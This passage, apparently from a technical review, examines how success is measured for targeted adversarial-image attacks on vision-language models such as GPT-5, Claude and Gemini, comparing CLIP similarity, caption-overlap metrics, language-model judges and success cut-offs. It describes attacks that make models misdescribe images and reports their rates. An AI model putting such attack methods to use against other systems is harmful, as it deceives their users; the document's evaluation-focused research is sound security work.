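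CLIP was right on 19.7% of the sets in which the false caption swapped two objects, and on 33.0% of those in which it swapped two attributes. People got 96.7% and 93.3%. When the false caption replaced an object with a different one, CLIP reached 83.7%. So the embedding reflects what is in the scene much better than how the parts relate, and shared wording can move it closer to the wrong caption. A scorer based on such embeddings could easily rate "A dog watches a kid eating a cake" as a close match for "A kid watches a dog eating a cake". Switching to an encoder trained only on text doesn't fix this. The best of the nine in Dumpala and colleagues' main comparison got 47% and 49% on the two kinds of swap, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small sentence encoder, got 19% and 25%.

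This weakness probably matters less in attack papers than in a test designed to expose it, because a failed attack seldom produces the target scene with its roles reversed. Negation could matter more, and it can also mislead keyword counts. Tran and Rossetto list negation among the things that earlier studies found CLIP handles unreliably.

Tran and Rossetto found that harmless rewording can greatly change search results. They ran 190 search queries against about a million video frames, changed the queries slightly, and measured how much the list of best-matching frames changed. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the list a great deal, and even adding a full stop had some effect. Shuffling the words of shortened queries had less effect than dropping words had. The experiment measured image rankings, not similarity between texts, so the size of these effects may not carry over to scoring answers.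 Still, the results suggest that two answers with the same meaning can get noticeably different scores.

Long answers may not fit in CLIP's text encoder, which accepts at most 77 tokens, including the start and end markers. OpenAI's software rejects longer text unless the user tells it to cut the excess. The supplement to *Chain of Attack* prints a 65-word answer from LLaVA about a cat on a bed, which barely fits at about 75 tokens with punctuation. Commercial assistants often write more than that, and if the assistant opens with remarks about the image's odd texture, the description of the target may fall beyond the limit. This was not a concern in 2023 because early victim models wrote one-line captions. An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking for a short caption, as Shahgir and colleagues do.

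### A scorer related to the surrogates

These papers use CLIP encoders both to compute the altered images and to score the answers. Xie and colleagues used ViT-B/16 as their surrogate and as one of their five scorers. Guo and colleagues computed their images on four CLIP models, including ViT-B/32, whose text encoder did all the scoring. If CLIP places girls with flowers too near vases with flowers, the attack may push the image towards a girl instead of a vase, the victim will describe a girl, and the scorer will rate that answer too highly for the same reason. The scorer embeds the victim's text and not the altered image, which weakens the link between the two errors but doesn't remove it.

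Xie and colleagues' table allows a partial check of whether the shared model inflated the score. If it did, the gain over clean images should be largest with ViT-B/16. On ViECap, their attack gained 36.1 points with ViT-B/16 and 43.0 with ViT-L/14, which was not a surrogate. The gains on SmallCap and Unidiffuser were also largest with ViT-L/14. The table therefore shows no sign that a text encoder favours attacks computed on its paired image encoder. But all five scorers are CLIP models, so the check can't rule out an error common to the whole family. A text encoder from outside that family would be a better control, and none of these papers includes one.

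### Caption overlap metrics

Image captioning researchers had automatic scores long before CLIP. BLEU measures the share of the answer's word sequences, from one to four words long, that also occur in a reference caption. METEOR also counts shared word stems and synonyms as matches. CIDEr counts shared word sequences and gives more weight to rare ones. Its scores start at 0 and can exceed 100.

Single-word BLEU shows how misleading such a count can be. Against the reference "A kid eating a cake", answer A ("A child eating birthday cake.") matches three words of five and gets 60%. Answer D ("A bird on a branch.") gets 40% for its two articles. Answer B, the vague but fair description, has eight words, matches the same two articles and gets 25%. In Zhang and colleagues' results, single-word BLEU is also high even for the weaker attack. On the victim InstructBLIP, AttackVLM scored 38.9 and their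 own attack 46.5, while on CIDEr the two scored 3.4 and 20.3.

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) estimated a floor for CIDEr scores by shuffling 1,000 true MS-COCO captions among the images a hundred times. The average score was 3.01. AttackVLM's 3.4, also measured against MS-COCO captions, therefore looks like no effect, which would be hard to guess from a BLEU score of 39.

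Schlarmann and Hein used CIDEr to measure untargeted attacks on OpenFlamingo, an openly available model to which they had full access. Its captions for clean MS-COCO images scored 84.0. The score fell to 9.6 when no pixel value changed by more than 1/255, and to 1.7 at 4/255, which is below the score for the shuffled captions. They rejected CIDEr for targeted attacks because it gives little weight to words that occur in every reference, and their references would all have been the same target sentence. Instead, they reported how often the answer contained the exact sentence, along with four-word BLEU, which gives partial credit. At 1/255, the answer contained a target sentence about side effects of vaccination 4% of the time, and BLEU was 10.0.

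Work on defences still commonly uses overlap metrics to measure how much of a correct caption survives an attack. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that their defence gains an average of 28 CIDEr points over earlier ones under strong attack. CIDEr suits this purpose because MS-COCO provides several human captions for each image. A transfer attack with one target sentence, or none, provides much less text to compare against.

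### Comparing attacks under one encoder

Embedding similarity takes very little compute and runs on an ordinary computer without fees. The same two texts get the same score every time, as long as the encoder's weights are available. Scores from a commercial judge model may not be reproducible, because its owner can change or withdraw the model.

The score also still separates attacks when the success rate is near 100%. Xie and colleagues built up their method in steps on Unidiffuser. The share of answers that their judge considered at least fooled barely moved, from 98.4% to 98.9%, while the CLIP average rose from 70.0 to 71.3, 73.8 and 75.2. The judge's average score, which counts answers that were only fooled as half a point, also rose at each step, from 90.0% to 94.2% overall.

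The score is most trustworthy when it compares attacks on one victim, with one set of targets and one encoder. On SmallCap and Unidiffuser it ranked all five attacks in the same order as the judge, and the same attack came first on all five victims under both scorers. Small leads are less reliable. On ViECap, the version of AttackVLM that matches the image directly to the target sentence averaged 77.0, and the version that matches it to a picture averaged 75.4. The judge reversed that order, with 69.3% and 76.6%.

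## Asking a language model to judge

Most recent papers on commercial assistants replace cosine similarity with GPTScore, a language model's rating of how similar two captions are. The model can match "child" with "kid" without a keyword list, and it usually rates unrelated captions close to 0, while CLIP gives them about 0.45. The name comes from a 2023 method by Jinlan Fu and colleagues that scored a text by the probability a language model assigned to its words, whereas the attack papers just ask a language model for a rating.

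### From two captions to one number

Li and colleagues used the protocol below, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and Shahgir and colleagues adopted it with small changes.

1. The experimenter shows the victim the clean target image and asks for a caption.
2. The experimenter shows the victim the altered image and asks for a caption with the same prompt.
3. A fixed prompt with both captions goes to a second language model, the judge.
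4. The judge returns a single number between 0 and 1, with no explanation.
5. The experimenter averages the numbers over all image pairs, which gives AvgSim, or counts the share that reach a cut-off, which gives the ASR. Many papers report both.

With $J$ for the judge, $f$ for the victim and $p$ for the caption prompt, the rating of the $i$-th pair and the average are

$$s_i = J\big(f(x_i^{\mathrm{tar}}, p),\; f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}}, p)\big), \qquad \mathrm{AvgSim} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

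Li and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric, ending with a rating scale, into the judge's prompt, and Shahgir and colleagues reused it almost word for word. The judge should give a higher rating if the two captions share a key subject, such as a person, a food or an event, or a context or topic. It should ignore differences in phrasing, sentence structure and minor detail. Extra information in one caption shouldn't lower the rating unless it contradicts the other.

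The table shows hand-assigned scores on that scale for the four invented answers, assuming the victim captioned the clean target as "A child eating a slice of cake at a table."

| Rating | Meaning in the rubric | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Nearly identical in meaning | |
| 0.8–0.9 | Same subject, highly related descriptions | A: A child eating birthday cake. |
| 0.7–0.8 | Same subject and core meaning, some details differ | |
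| 0.5–0.7 | Same subject, but a different perspective or missing details | B, on a generous reading: A young person at a table with food. |
| 0.3–0.5 | Related but not highly similar: same general theme, different descriptions | B, on a strict reading |
| 0.0–0.2 | Different subjects or unrelated meanings | C: A blurry abstract pattern. D: A bird on a branch. |

Answer B describes the child as a young person and the cake as food. The rubric doesn't specify whether the judge should treat these changes as missing details or as a different description. B counts as a success either way at a cut-off of 0.3, but at 0.5 it counts only if the judge treats them as missing details. The bands also overlap at 0.5, the cut-off that Shahgir and colleagues use, so a rating of exactly 0.5 can mean "same subject" or only "same general theme". No band covers ratings between 0.2 and 0.3.

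### What the rubric rewards

The instruction to ignore fine detail is sensible for this task, because assistants write in different styles and a victim model can leave out a detail such as a tablecloth even when the attack succeeded. But the instruction also makes a high rating poor evidence that the attack carried over the details of the target scene. Showing that requires a stricter scorer, such as KMR@3.

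The emphasis on the key subject can reward accidental overlap, as generic keywords do. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the source image showed a person holding a large carp, and the target text was about a man flying a kite in a park. When they added random noise to the altered image, the victim's captions drifted from the target back towards the source, including "A man holding a fish in the grass." The man and the grass fit the target, but the fish comes from the source. A judge that applies the rubric could reasonably put this caption in the 0.3–0.5 band. But part of the similarity did not come from the attack, because the source already had a person in it.

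The judge can't correct for this because it never receives the source caption. For the same reason, it gives answers C and D the same rating, although the victim no longer mentions the bird in C and describes it correctly in D. Equal ratings are fair for a targeted attack, since neither answer shows that the attack worked, but they make the rating unsuitable for measuring whether an attack merely confused the victim.

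### The average and the success rate

AvgSim stays slightly above zero even when an attack almost never works. Shahgir and colleagues tested AnyAttack on six open-weight victims and found an ASR of 0.4% and an AvgSim of 0.05 on pairs of ImageNet photographs. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects, the ASR was 1.2% and the AvgSim was 0.11. Two unrelated photographs taken in people's homes probably have more in common than two unrelated ImageNet pictures.

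The floor can make AvgSim and the ASR rank test sets differently. Shahgir and colleagues also tested PRAFAttack, a strong recent transfer attack, at the small budget of 8/255. It succeeded on 22.5% of the ImageNet pairs and 19.3% of the ObjectNet pairs, but its AvgSim was higher on ObjectNet, at 0.286 against 0.263. Comparing AvgSim across test sets is therefore risky, though the problem is much smaller than with CLIP scores.

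On a single test set, AvgSim uses more of the information in the ratings than ASR does. An answer that improves from 0.55 to 0.85 raises AvgSim but doesn't change the ASR with a threshold of 0.5. Shahgir and colleagues tested whether their method, SPARK, significantly improved PRAFAttack, using 3,000 image pairs per victim. After 600 optimization steps, the ASR gain on the victim InternVL3.5 was 1.7 points, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The AvgSim gain on the same answers was 0.015, which was clearly significant.

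The two figures are most informative together. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR of 60% and an AvgSim of 0.27 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking, using a success cut-off of 0.3. Even if all the failures were rated 0, the successes could average no more than 0.27/0.60 = 0.45, so the typical success was in the band for captions that share a general theme. On OpenAI's o3, the same attack had an ASR of 81% and an AvgSim of 0.63. Since failures are rated below 0.3, the successes must have averaged at least 0.7, so a success on o3 usually meant that the victim described the target's subject.

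There is also an exact relation between the two measures. An answer with a rating of 0.7 counts as a success at every cut-off from 0 to 0.7, which is 70% of the possible cut-offs. Adding this up over all answers gives

$$\mathrm{AvgSim} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{ASR}(\tau)\, d\tau$$

AvgSim is the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over all cut-offs, while a paper that reports the ASR at one cut-off gives one of the values in that average.

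### When the victim writes its own reference

The victim supplies both captions, so the score also depends on how it captions the clean target. If it captions the cake picture vaguely, as "A person with some food", answer B means almost the same as the reference and could get 0.9 or more. Answer A would also do well, since extra information doesn't lower the score. If the victim miscaptions the picture as "A boy opening a present", answer A may get only 0.3 or 0.4.

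If the victim misreads the target and the altered image in the same way, the rating will be high. This is defensible because the attack has made the victim treat both images the same way, but a person who looked at the target image might not recognize it in the victim's answer.

The judge can't detect any of these cases because it receives only text. An evaluator could have people check the victim's captions of the clean targets once for each victim, then reuse the checked captions for every attack on the same targets. As with keyword rates, the evaluator could also use the clean targets to estimate the ceiling, by having the victim caption each one twice and the judge rate the two captions against each other. The ceiling is probably below 1.0 because an assistant seldom describes a picture the same way twice.

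Random variation between captions can have little effect on the measured ASR when the test is large. Shahgir and colleagues let the victim models answer with some randomness, as the models' makers recommend. When they evaluated one of their perturbation generators a second time, its ASR changed from 53.4% to 53.2% on one test set, from 40.8% to 41.0% on another, and from 19.9% to 20.0% on ObjectNet. Each of these rates is an average over 6,000 answers.

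### Short captions and open descriptions

Shahgir and colleagues limit the caption to one sentence of at most 20 words, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set no limit. If an altered image contains traces of both the bird and the cake, a long description may mention both, along with the odd texture of the picture. The judge may still rate it highly, since the bird is extra information. A 20-word caption forces the victim model to mention only one, and the rating could then be close to 0 or close to 0.9. Short captions also leave out secondary objects, so the comparison depends even more on the main subject. It isn't obvious in advance which prompt will produce the higher success rate.

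The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's October 2026 test of four prompts, at a cut-off of 0.3 on 100 altered images per victim model.

| Caption prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| Describe in detail, with a focus on the main subject and key elements | 91% | 80% | 61% |
| Describe the primary objects and scene concisely | 92% | 82% | 64% |
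| Name the main visual contents | 90% | 80% | 62% |

No victim's success rate changes by more than three images, which is good evidence that small changes of wording don't matter much. It is weaker evidence about caption length, because none of the prompts sets a word limit. Three of them also ask the victim to focus on the main contents, which the rubric rewards anyway. The cut-off of 0.3 also matters, because an answer can lose a good deal of its rating and still count as a success. On GPT-5, many answers in this paper had ratings between 0.3 and 0.5, so the same test at 0.5 might have shown larger changes.

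### Changing the judge

The protocol doesn't fix which model does the judging. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used GPT-4o. Shahgir and colleagues used Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In November 2026 they published a test of how much this choice matters, in which they gave the same captions and rubric to GPT-6.1 Terra, a commercial model from OpenAI. The test covered 36,000 caption pairs, from two attacks on six open-weight victims with three sets of 1,000 image pairs. The attacks were PRAFAttack, which starts from random noise, and a version of it that uses a starting point generated by SPARK instead.

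The two judges' ratings were highly correlated (0.937), but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, so it doesn't reflect a constant difference between them. The table shows how the higher ratings affect the average ASR at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Image pairs | Judge | PRAFAttack | PRAFAttack with SPARK | Gain in ASR (points) | Gain in AvgSim |
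|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | Qwen3.8-27B | 72.6% | 76.2% | 3.7 | 0.029 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4% | 85.3% | 2.9 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet, other classes | Qwen3.8-27B | 69.5% | 74.3% | 4.8 | 0.032 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 80.2% | 84.1% | 3.8 | 0.029 |
| ObjectNet | Qwen3.8-27B | 53.6% | 59.6% | 5.9 | 0.033 |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.6% | 73.0% | 4.4 | 0.029 |

PRAFAttack's success rate rose by 10 to 15 points with the same images, victims and captions. That rise is more than twice the gain from the new method on every test set. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, report an average lead of 11.6 points over the strongest earlier attack on ten commercial models. This problem doesn't affect a lead within one paper if one judge rated all the attacks. But if two papers used different judges, their rates could differ by that much even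 for equally good attacks.

PRAFAttack with SPARK beat PRAFAttack alone in all 18 combinations of victim and test set, under both judges. The order of the victims was less stable. On the first set of images, Qwen3.8-27B's ratings made Qwen3-VL the easiest victim for PRAFAttack, followed by InternVL3.5 and then Gemma 4. GPT-6.1 Terra's ratings reversed this order. The gaps are only one or two points, but claims about which model is most vulnerable often depend on gaps this small.

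The victims may have changed places because Qwen3.8-27B is slightly more generous to captions from a model of its own family, perhaps due to similar wording. The difference between the two judges was smallest for Qwen3-VL's captions in all six comparisons, at 0.095 to 0.108, compared with up to 0.131 for the other victims. Shahgir and colleagues don't discuss this, and the differences are too small to rule out other explanations.

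The test shows that GPT-6.1 Terra is more lenient than Qwen3.8-27B, but not which of the two people would agree with more. The paper's attack success rates for commercial assistants, such as 36.8% on GPT-6.1 Sol, all come from Qwen3.8-27B and would probably have been higher with GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge.

### Why a constant shift has uneven effects

Suppose a lenient judge adds the same amount $c$ to every rating of a strict judge. An answer then passes the cut-off $\tau$ under the lenient judge whenever it would have passed $\tau - c$ under the strict one:

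$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{lenient}}(\tau) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{strict}}(\tau - c)$$

With $c = 0.116$, a cut-off of 0.5 under GPT-6.1 Terra is roughly equivalent to a cut-off of 0.38 under Qwen3.8-27B. The extra successes are the answers that Qwen3.8-27B rated between 0.38 and 0.5. The more such answers an attack produces, the more its success rate rises when GPT-6.1 Terra replaces Qwen3.8-27B as the judge.

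One attack's gain over another can therefore change even when the gain in AvgSim doesn't. Here is an invented example with five images.

| | Old attack's ratings | New attack's ratings | Gain in AvgSim | ASR at 0.5, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 0.10, 0.20, 0.42, 0.45, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.52, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.06 | 20% and 60% |
| Lenient judge (+0.10) | 0.20, 0.30, 0.52, 0.55, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.62, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.06 | 60% and 60% |

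The new attack raises the ratings of the same three answers by the same amount under both judges. Under the strict judge, those ratings go from below the cut-off to above it, so the gain is 40 points. Under the lenient judge, the old attack was already above the cut-off on those images, so there is no gain.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Shahgir and colleagues' test. AvgSim is the ASR averaged over all cut-offs, so SPARK's AvgSim gain of 0.029 is an average gain of 2.9 points in ASR. Under Qwen3.8-27B the gain at a cut-off of 0.5 was 3.7 points, so that cut-off happened to favour SPARK a little. Under GPT-6.1 Terra it was 2.9 points, about the same as the average.

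Shahgir and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the lenient judge leaving fewer failures to convert. The averages fit this explanation, since SPARK turned about one in seven of PRAFAttack's remaining failures into successes under Qwen3.8-27B and about one in six under GPT-6.1 Terra. Not every victim follows this pattern. On the same images, the gain fell from 5.5 to 2.0 points on Gemma 4 but rose from 2.2 to 3.0 on Phi-4, the most resistant victim. Many of Phi-4's answers had low ratings, so the more lenient judge may have brought the cut-off closer to the answers that SPARK improved.

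An evaluator who had to switch judges could raise the cut-off by the average difference between the judges' scores, here to about 0.62. This is a rough correction, since the difference may vary across the scale. Reporting AvgSim with the ASR is simpler and lets readers see whether a gain depends on the cut-off.

### A judge with three categories

Xie and colleagues proposed a different judge for their transfer attack, Chain of Attack, hoping to give the field a unified way to compute the ASR. The judge, for which they suggest GPT-4, receives a caption of the clean source image, the target sentence and the victim's answer. The victim writes only the answer, so it has no influence on the reference texts. The judge reasons step by step, then returns 0 if the answer is similar to the source caption, 0.5 if it is unrelated to both source and target, or 1 if its main objects match the target.

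In the last category of their printed prompt, Xie and colleagues ask whether the generated text is similar to "the actual generated text", but they must mean the target text. The printed examples suggest that GPT-4 compared the text with the target anyway. For a target of three zebras standing in the grass, it gave a score of 1 to "A group of zebras standing next to each other."

The categories don't cover half-right answers, though. For a target of a bird on a silver truck, one victim model output "A close up of a cat semi truck." The judge rated the attack partially successful and returned 0.5 because the truck matched but the bird was missing. Under the prompt, 0.5 is for answers unrelated to the target, so the middle score mixes half-right answers with unrelated ones.

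Readers can find such cases by reading the judge's written reasoning, but not from GPTScore's bare number. The reasoning also exposes the judge's mistakes. In another example, the target was a person on a bed with a cat, and the victim described a table with a laptop. The judge's explanation at one point gives the table and laptop as the target text, although the final score of 0.5 was right.

For the four invented answers, this judge would probably give A a 1, B either 1 or 0.5, C a 0.5 and D a 0. It separates C from D, which GPTScore doesn't, but it gives a blurry abstract pattern half the credit of a perfect hit. Xie and colleagues call the average of these scores the targeted ASR, though it is closer to AvgSim than to a success rate. They also report a "fool" rate, the share of answers that score 0.5 or 1.

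These two figures are enough to recover the share of full successes. If a share $t$ of the answers scores 1 and a share $h$ scores 0.5, then

$$\text{Target} = t + \tfrac{1}{2}h, \qquad \text{Fool} = t + h, \qquad \text{so} \quad t = 2\,\text{Target} - \text{Fool}$$

The table applies this to the published results for Chain of Attack at a budget of 8/255.

| Victim | Target | Fool | Share that scored 1 |
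|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| Unidiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 22.5% | 0.3% |

On the small captioning models, the published figure is close to the share of full successes or moderately above it. On LLaVA and GPT-4o, almost all of the published figure comes from half credit. Chain of Attack's published targeted ASR of 11.4% on GPT-4o corresponds to about three full successes in a thousand images. The strongest earlier attack in the comparison has a targeted ASR of 2.7% and about the same share of full successes. Chain of Attack made GPT-4o give unrelated answers more often than the earlier attacks did, but by this judge's verdicts it was no better at making GPT-4o describe the target.

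## Where the cut-off for success is set

Raising the cut-off from 0.3, which Li and colleagues use, to 0.5, which Jia and colleagues use, can change a reported success rate by 25 percentage points or more, even if the images, answers and ratings stay the same.

### One set of ratings, several success rates

The attack success rate $\mathrm{ASR}(\tau)$ is the share of answers rated at least the cut-off $\tau$. As $\tau$ rises, the rate drops each time $\tau$ passes a rating that some answers received, by the share of answers with that rating, and otherwise stays constant.

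Suppose a judge rates ten answers 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The table gives the success rate at seven cut-offs, first counting ratings at or above the cut-off as successes, then counting only ratings above it.

| Cut-off | Rating at least the cut-off | Rating above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 20% |
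| 0.8 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0% |

A paper could report a 70% or a 30% success rate for this attack, depending on which of two cut-offs from other papers it used. The mean rating is 0.43 in either case.

### M-Attack at seven cut-offs

Li and colleagues published such a table for 1,000 images, comparing their M-Attack with AnyAttack, an earlier method that generates the perturbation with a trained network.

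| Cut-off | GPT-4o: AnyAttack | GPT-4o: M-Attack | Gemini 2.0: AnyAttack | Gemini 2.0: M-Attack | Claude 3.5: AnyAttack | Claude 3.5: M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 31.4% | 76.3% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 6.1% | 44.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 6.1% | 44.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 0.8% | 28.4% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
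| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 0.1% | 15.0% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack's success rate is 86.8% at 0.3, the cut-off Li and colleagues chose, 61.4% at 0.5, and 5.6% at the strictest cut-off. Jia and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 and reported 60.3% for the same attack on the same model. Because the two rates at 0.5 are so close, most of the gap between Jia and colleagues' figure and the 95% that Li and colleagues originally reported comes from the cut-off. The rest appeared when Li and colleagues went from 100 images to 1,000 and their rate at 0.3 fell from 95% to 86.8%, a slightly larger drop than sampling error would usually produce.

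AnyAttack depends much more on the low cut-off than M-Attack does. On GPT-4o, raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.4 removes four fifths of AnyAttack's successes and about 30% of M-Attack's. Most of AnyAttack's successes at 0.3 were therefore answers that the judge scored as only loosely related to the target. M-Attack's success rate is about twice AnyAttack's at 0.3, seven times at 0.5 and 22 times at 0.7.

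### "Above" or "at least"

The rows for cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical for both attacks on all three victims, and so are the rows for 0.6 and 0.7. Unless someone copied the rows by mistake, the judge, GPT-4o, gave none of the 6,000 answers a rating between 0.4 and 0.5 or between 0.6 and 0.7. It was asked for a number between 0 and 1 but seems to have used only a few round values.

The published rates fit two sets of ratings, depending on whether Li and colleagues counted a rating equal to the cut-off as a success. If they did, no answer had a rating from 0.4 up to just under 0.5, or from 0.6 up to just under 0.7. With ratings to one decimal place, the judge would have used 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, and 0.9 or more, which are the lower ends of the bands in the rubric. If the rating had to exceed the cut-off, the values were 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0.

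The choice between "at least" and "more than" matters when a judge uses only a few round values, because a large share of the ratings can then equal the cut-off exactly. It would hardly matter if ratings were spread evenly over many decimals. If the judge used 0.3 and 0.5 with nothing in between, 25.4% of GPT-4o's answers under M-Attack would be rated exactly 0.3. Requiring more than 0.3 would then cut the attack's success rate from 86.8% to 61.4%, the same drop as raising the cut-off from at least 0.3 to at least 0.5.

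Papers differ on whether a score must exceed the cut-off or only reach it. Li and colleagues require a score above 0.3, and Yuan and colleagues require one above 0.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require at least 0.3. Shahgir and colleagues require at least 0.5 in their main text, but they describe their plot of success rates over many cut-offs as counting scores greater than each one.

The text of a paper may also differ from its code, and Yuan and colleagues published enough numbers to test this. They report the mean rating (AvgSim) and success rates at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. For M-Attack-V2, the later version of M-Attack, on Gemini-3-flash, the rates are 84.1%, 47.5%, 28.1% and 2.3%. Suppose ratings have one decimal place and a success must exceed the cut-off. Then 84.1% of the answers had at least 0.4, 47.5% had at least 0.6, 28.1% had at least 0.8 and 2.3% had 1.0. Even if all the failures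 had a rating of 0, the mean could not be lower than

$$0.4(0.841) + 0.2(0.475) + 0.2(0.281) + 0.2(0.023) = 0.492$$

The reported mean is 0.437. If a rating equal to the cut-off counts as a success, the first factor becomes 0.3 and the minimum mean is 0.408, which is consistent with the reported value. Counting only ratings above the cut-off leads to the same contradiction for all four strong attacks on all six commercial victims tested without extended reasoning. Yuan and colleagues therefore probably counted ratings of at least 0.5, although they wrote "> 0.5". GPT-4o may instead have often given ratings such as 0.35, in which case the calculation doesn't apply.

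An evaluator can avoid ties between a score and the cut-off by setting the cut-off between the values the judge uses. With ratings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a cut-off of 0.4 produces the same successes as "at least 0.5", whether the code uses "above" or "at least".

### When the order changes

On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack succeeds more often than M-Attack at a cut-off of 0.3, by 21.1% to 19.4%. At 0.4, M-Attack leads by 5.5% to 4.6%. Both leads are small enough to be sampling error, even with 1,000 images. M-Attack's lead at 0.6 and above, 3.1% to 1.5%, is less likely to be sampling error, but neither attack works well there. The two attacks are close to tied on Claude 3.5, and the choice of cut-off determines which one appears to win.

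Li and colleagues describe this result as their method, M-Attack, outperforming AnyAttack at cut-offs larger than 0.3. That is accurate, but their main results use a cut-off of 0.3. In their main table, which covers 100 images, M-Attack leads on Claude 3.5 at that cut-off by 29% to 23%. In the larger sample, AnyAttack leads at 0.3, and M-Attack leads only at higher cut-offs.

Yuan and colleagues provide the largest set of threshold tables. They tested seven earlier attacks and their own FRA-Attack on 15 victim models, using 1,000 image pairs for the four strongest attacks. Each cell in the table gives the figure for M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack, followed by the figure for FRA-Attack.

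| Victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | AvgSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.5 / 72.3 | 41.2 / 46.9 | 24.2 / 33.6 | 2.2 / 3.3 | 0.383 / 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.6 / 75.4 | 37.9 / 44.5 | 21.8 / 26.8 | 1.5 / 3.8 | 0.369 / 0.411 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.2 / 94.2 | 64.5 / 76.8 | 45.4 / 58.5 | 6.5 / 12.1 | 0.536 / 0.613 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.3 / 92.1 | 62.9 / 72.9 | 47.9 / 57.3 | 7.0 / 12.1 | 0.531 / 0.595 |
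| Gemini-3-flash | 84.1 / 84.4 | 47.5 / 50.8 | 28.1 / 32.5 | 2.3 / 4.0 | 0.437 / 0.456 |
| Gemini-3-flash, thinking | 80.5 / 79.7 | 45.4 / 51.0 | 28.1 / 34.8 | 2.2 / 4.6 | 0.426 / 0.456 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 91.5 / 92.9 | 65.9 / 67.4 | 48.6 / 45.5 | 5.4 / 5.2 | 0.544 / 0.545 |

FRA-Attack is the stronger attack overall at all four cut-offs. It is ahead in 53 of the 60 combinations of victim and cut-off, and four of the seven exceptions are on a single open-weight victim, Gemma-3-27B-it. In the other three, M-Attack-V2 leads by at most about three points, on the thinking version of Gemini-3-flash at 0.3 and on Gemini-2.5-flash at 0.7 and 0.9. Yuan and colleagues write that the order of the methods is the same at all four cut-offs, which is true for most victims but not all.

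The size of FRA-Attack's lead depends on the cut-off. On Claude Opus 4.6, it is 2.0 points at 0.3, 12.3 at 0.5, 13.1 at 0.7 and 5.6 at 0.9. Gaps tend to shrink at low cut-offs, where both attacks succeed on nearly every image, and at high ones, where both fail on nearly every image. The FRA-Attack paper's headline gain of 12.3 points on this model would have been 2.0 points under Li and colleagues' rule.

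The cut-off can also change which victim model appears more robust. All four strong attacks have a higher success rate on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-5.2 at a cut-off of 0.3, but a lower one at 0.5 and 0.7. M-Attack, for instance, scores 55.4% on GPT-5.4 and 51.6% on GPT-5.2 at 0.3, but 10.4% and 13.5% at 0.7. GPT-5.4's answers were more often loosely related to the target and less often a close match.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report several cut-offs for VISTA-Victim, the version of their attack that is allowed to query the victim model while preparing the image. They used 100 image pairs per victim.

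| Victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The decline is steepest on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where more than half of the successes disappear at 0.5 and six in seven at 0.7. VISTA-Victim's advantage over earlier attacks at 0.3 is also largest on this model, with a success rate of 70% against 20% for Jia and colleagues' FOA-Attack. But the paper reports no rates for the earlier attacks at higher cut-offs, so we can't tell how much of that advantage remains at 0.5.

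The missing rates matter even more on GPT-5. At a cut-off of 0.3, VISTA-Victim and M-Attack are nearly tied, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely (91.5% to 99.0% and 90.2% to 98.4%). M-Attack's large lead on KMR@2 suggests that it may overtake VISTA-Victim at a higher cut-off, but only a threshold table with both attacks would show whether it does.

### The judge's floor

A low cut-off also raises the measured success rate of attacks that have little or no effect. None of these threshold tables includes a row for unaltered source images, but Yuan and colleagues' four weakest attacks can stand in for one, because they had almost no effect on the newer commercial victim models. AttackVLM, for example, has a mean rating of 0.06 on GPT-5.2, and its success rate is 8% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 1% at 0.5.

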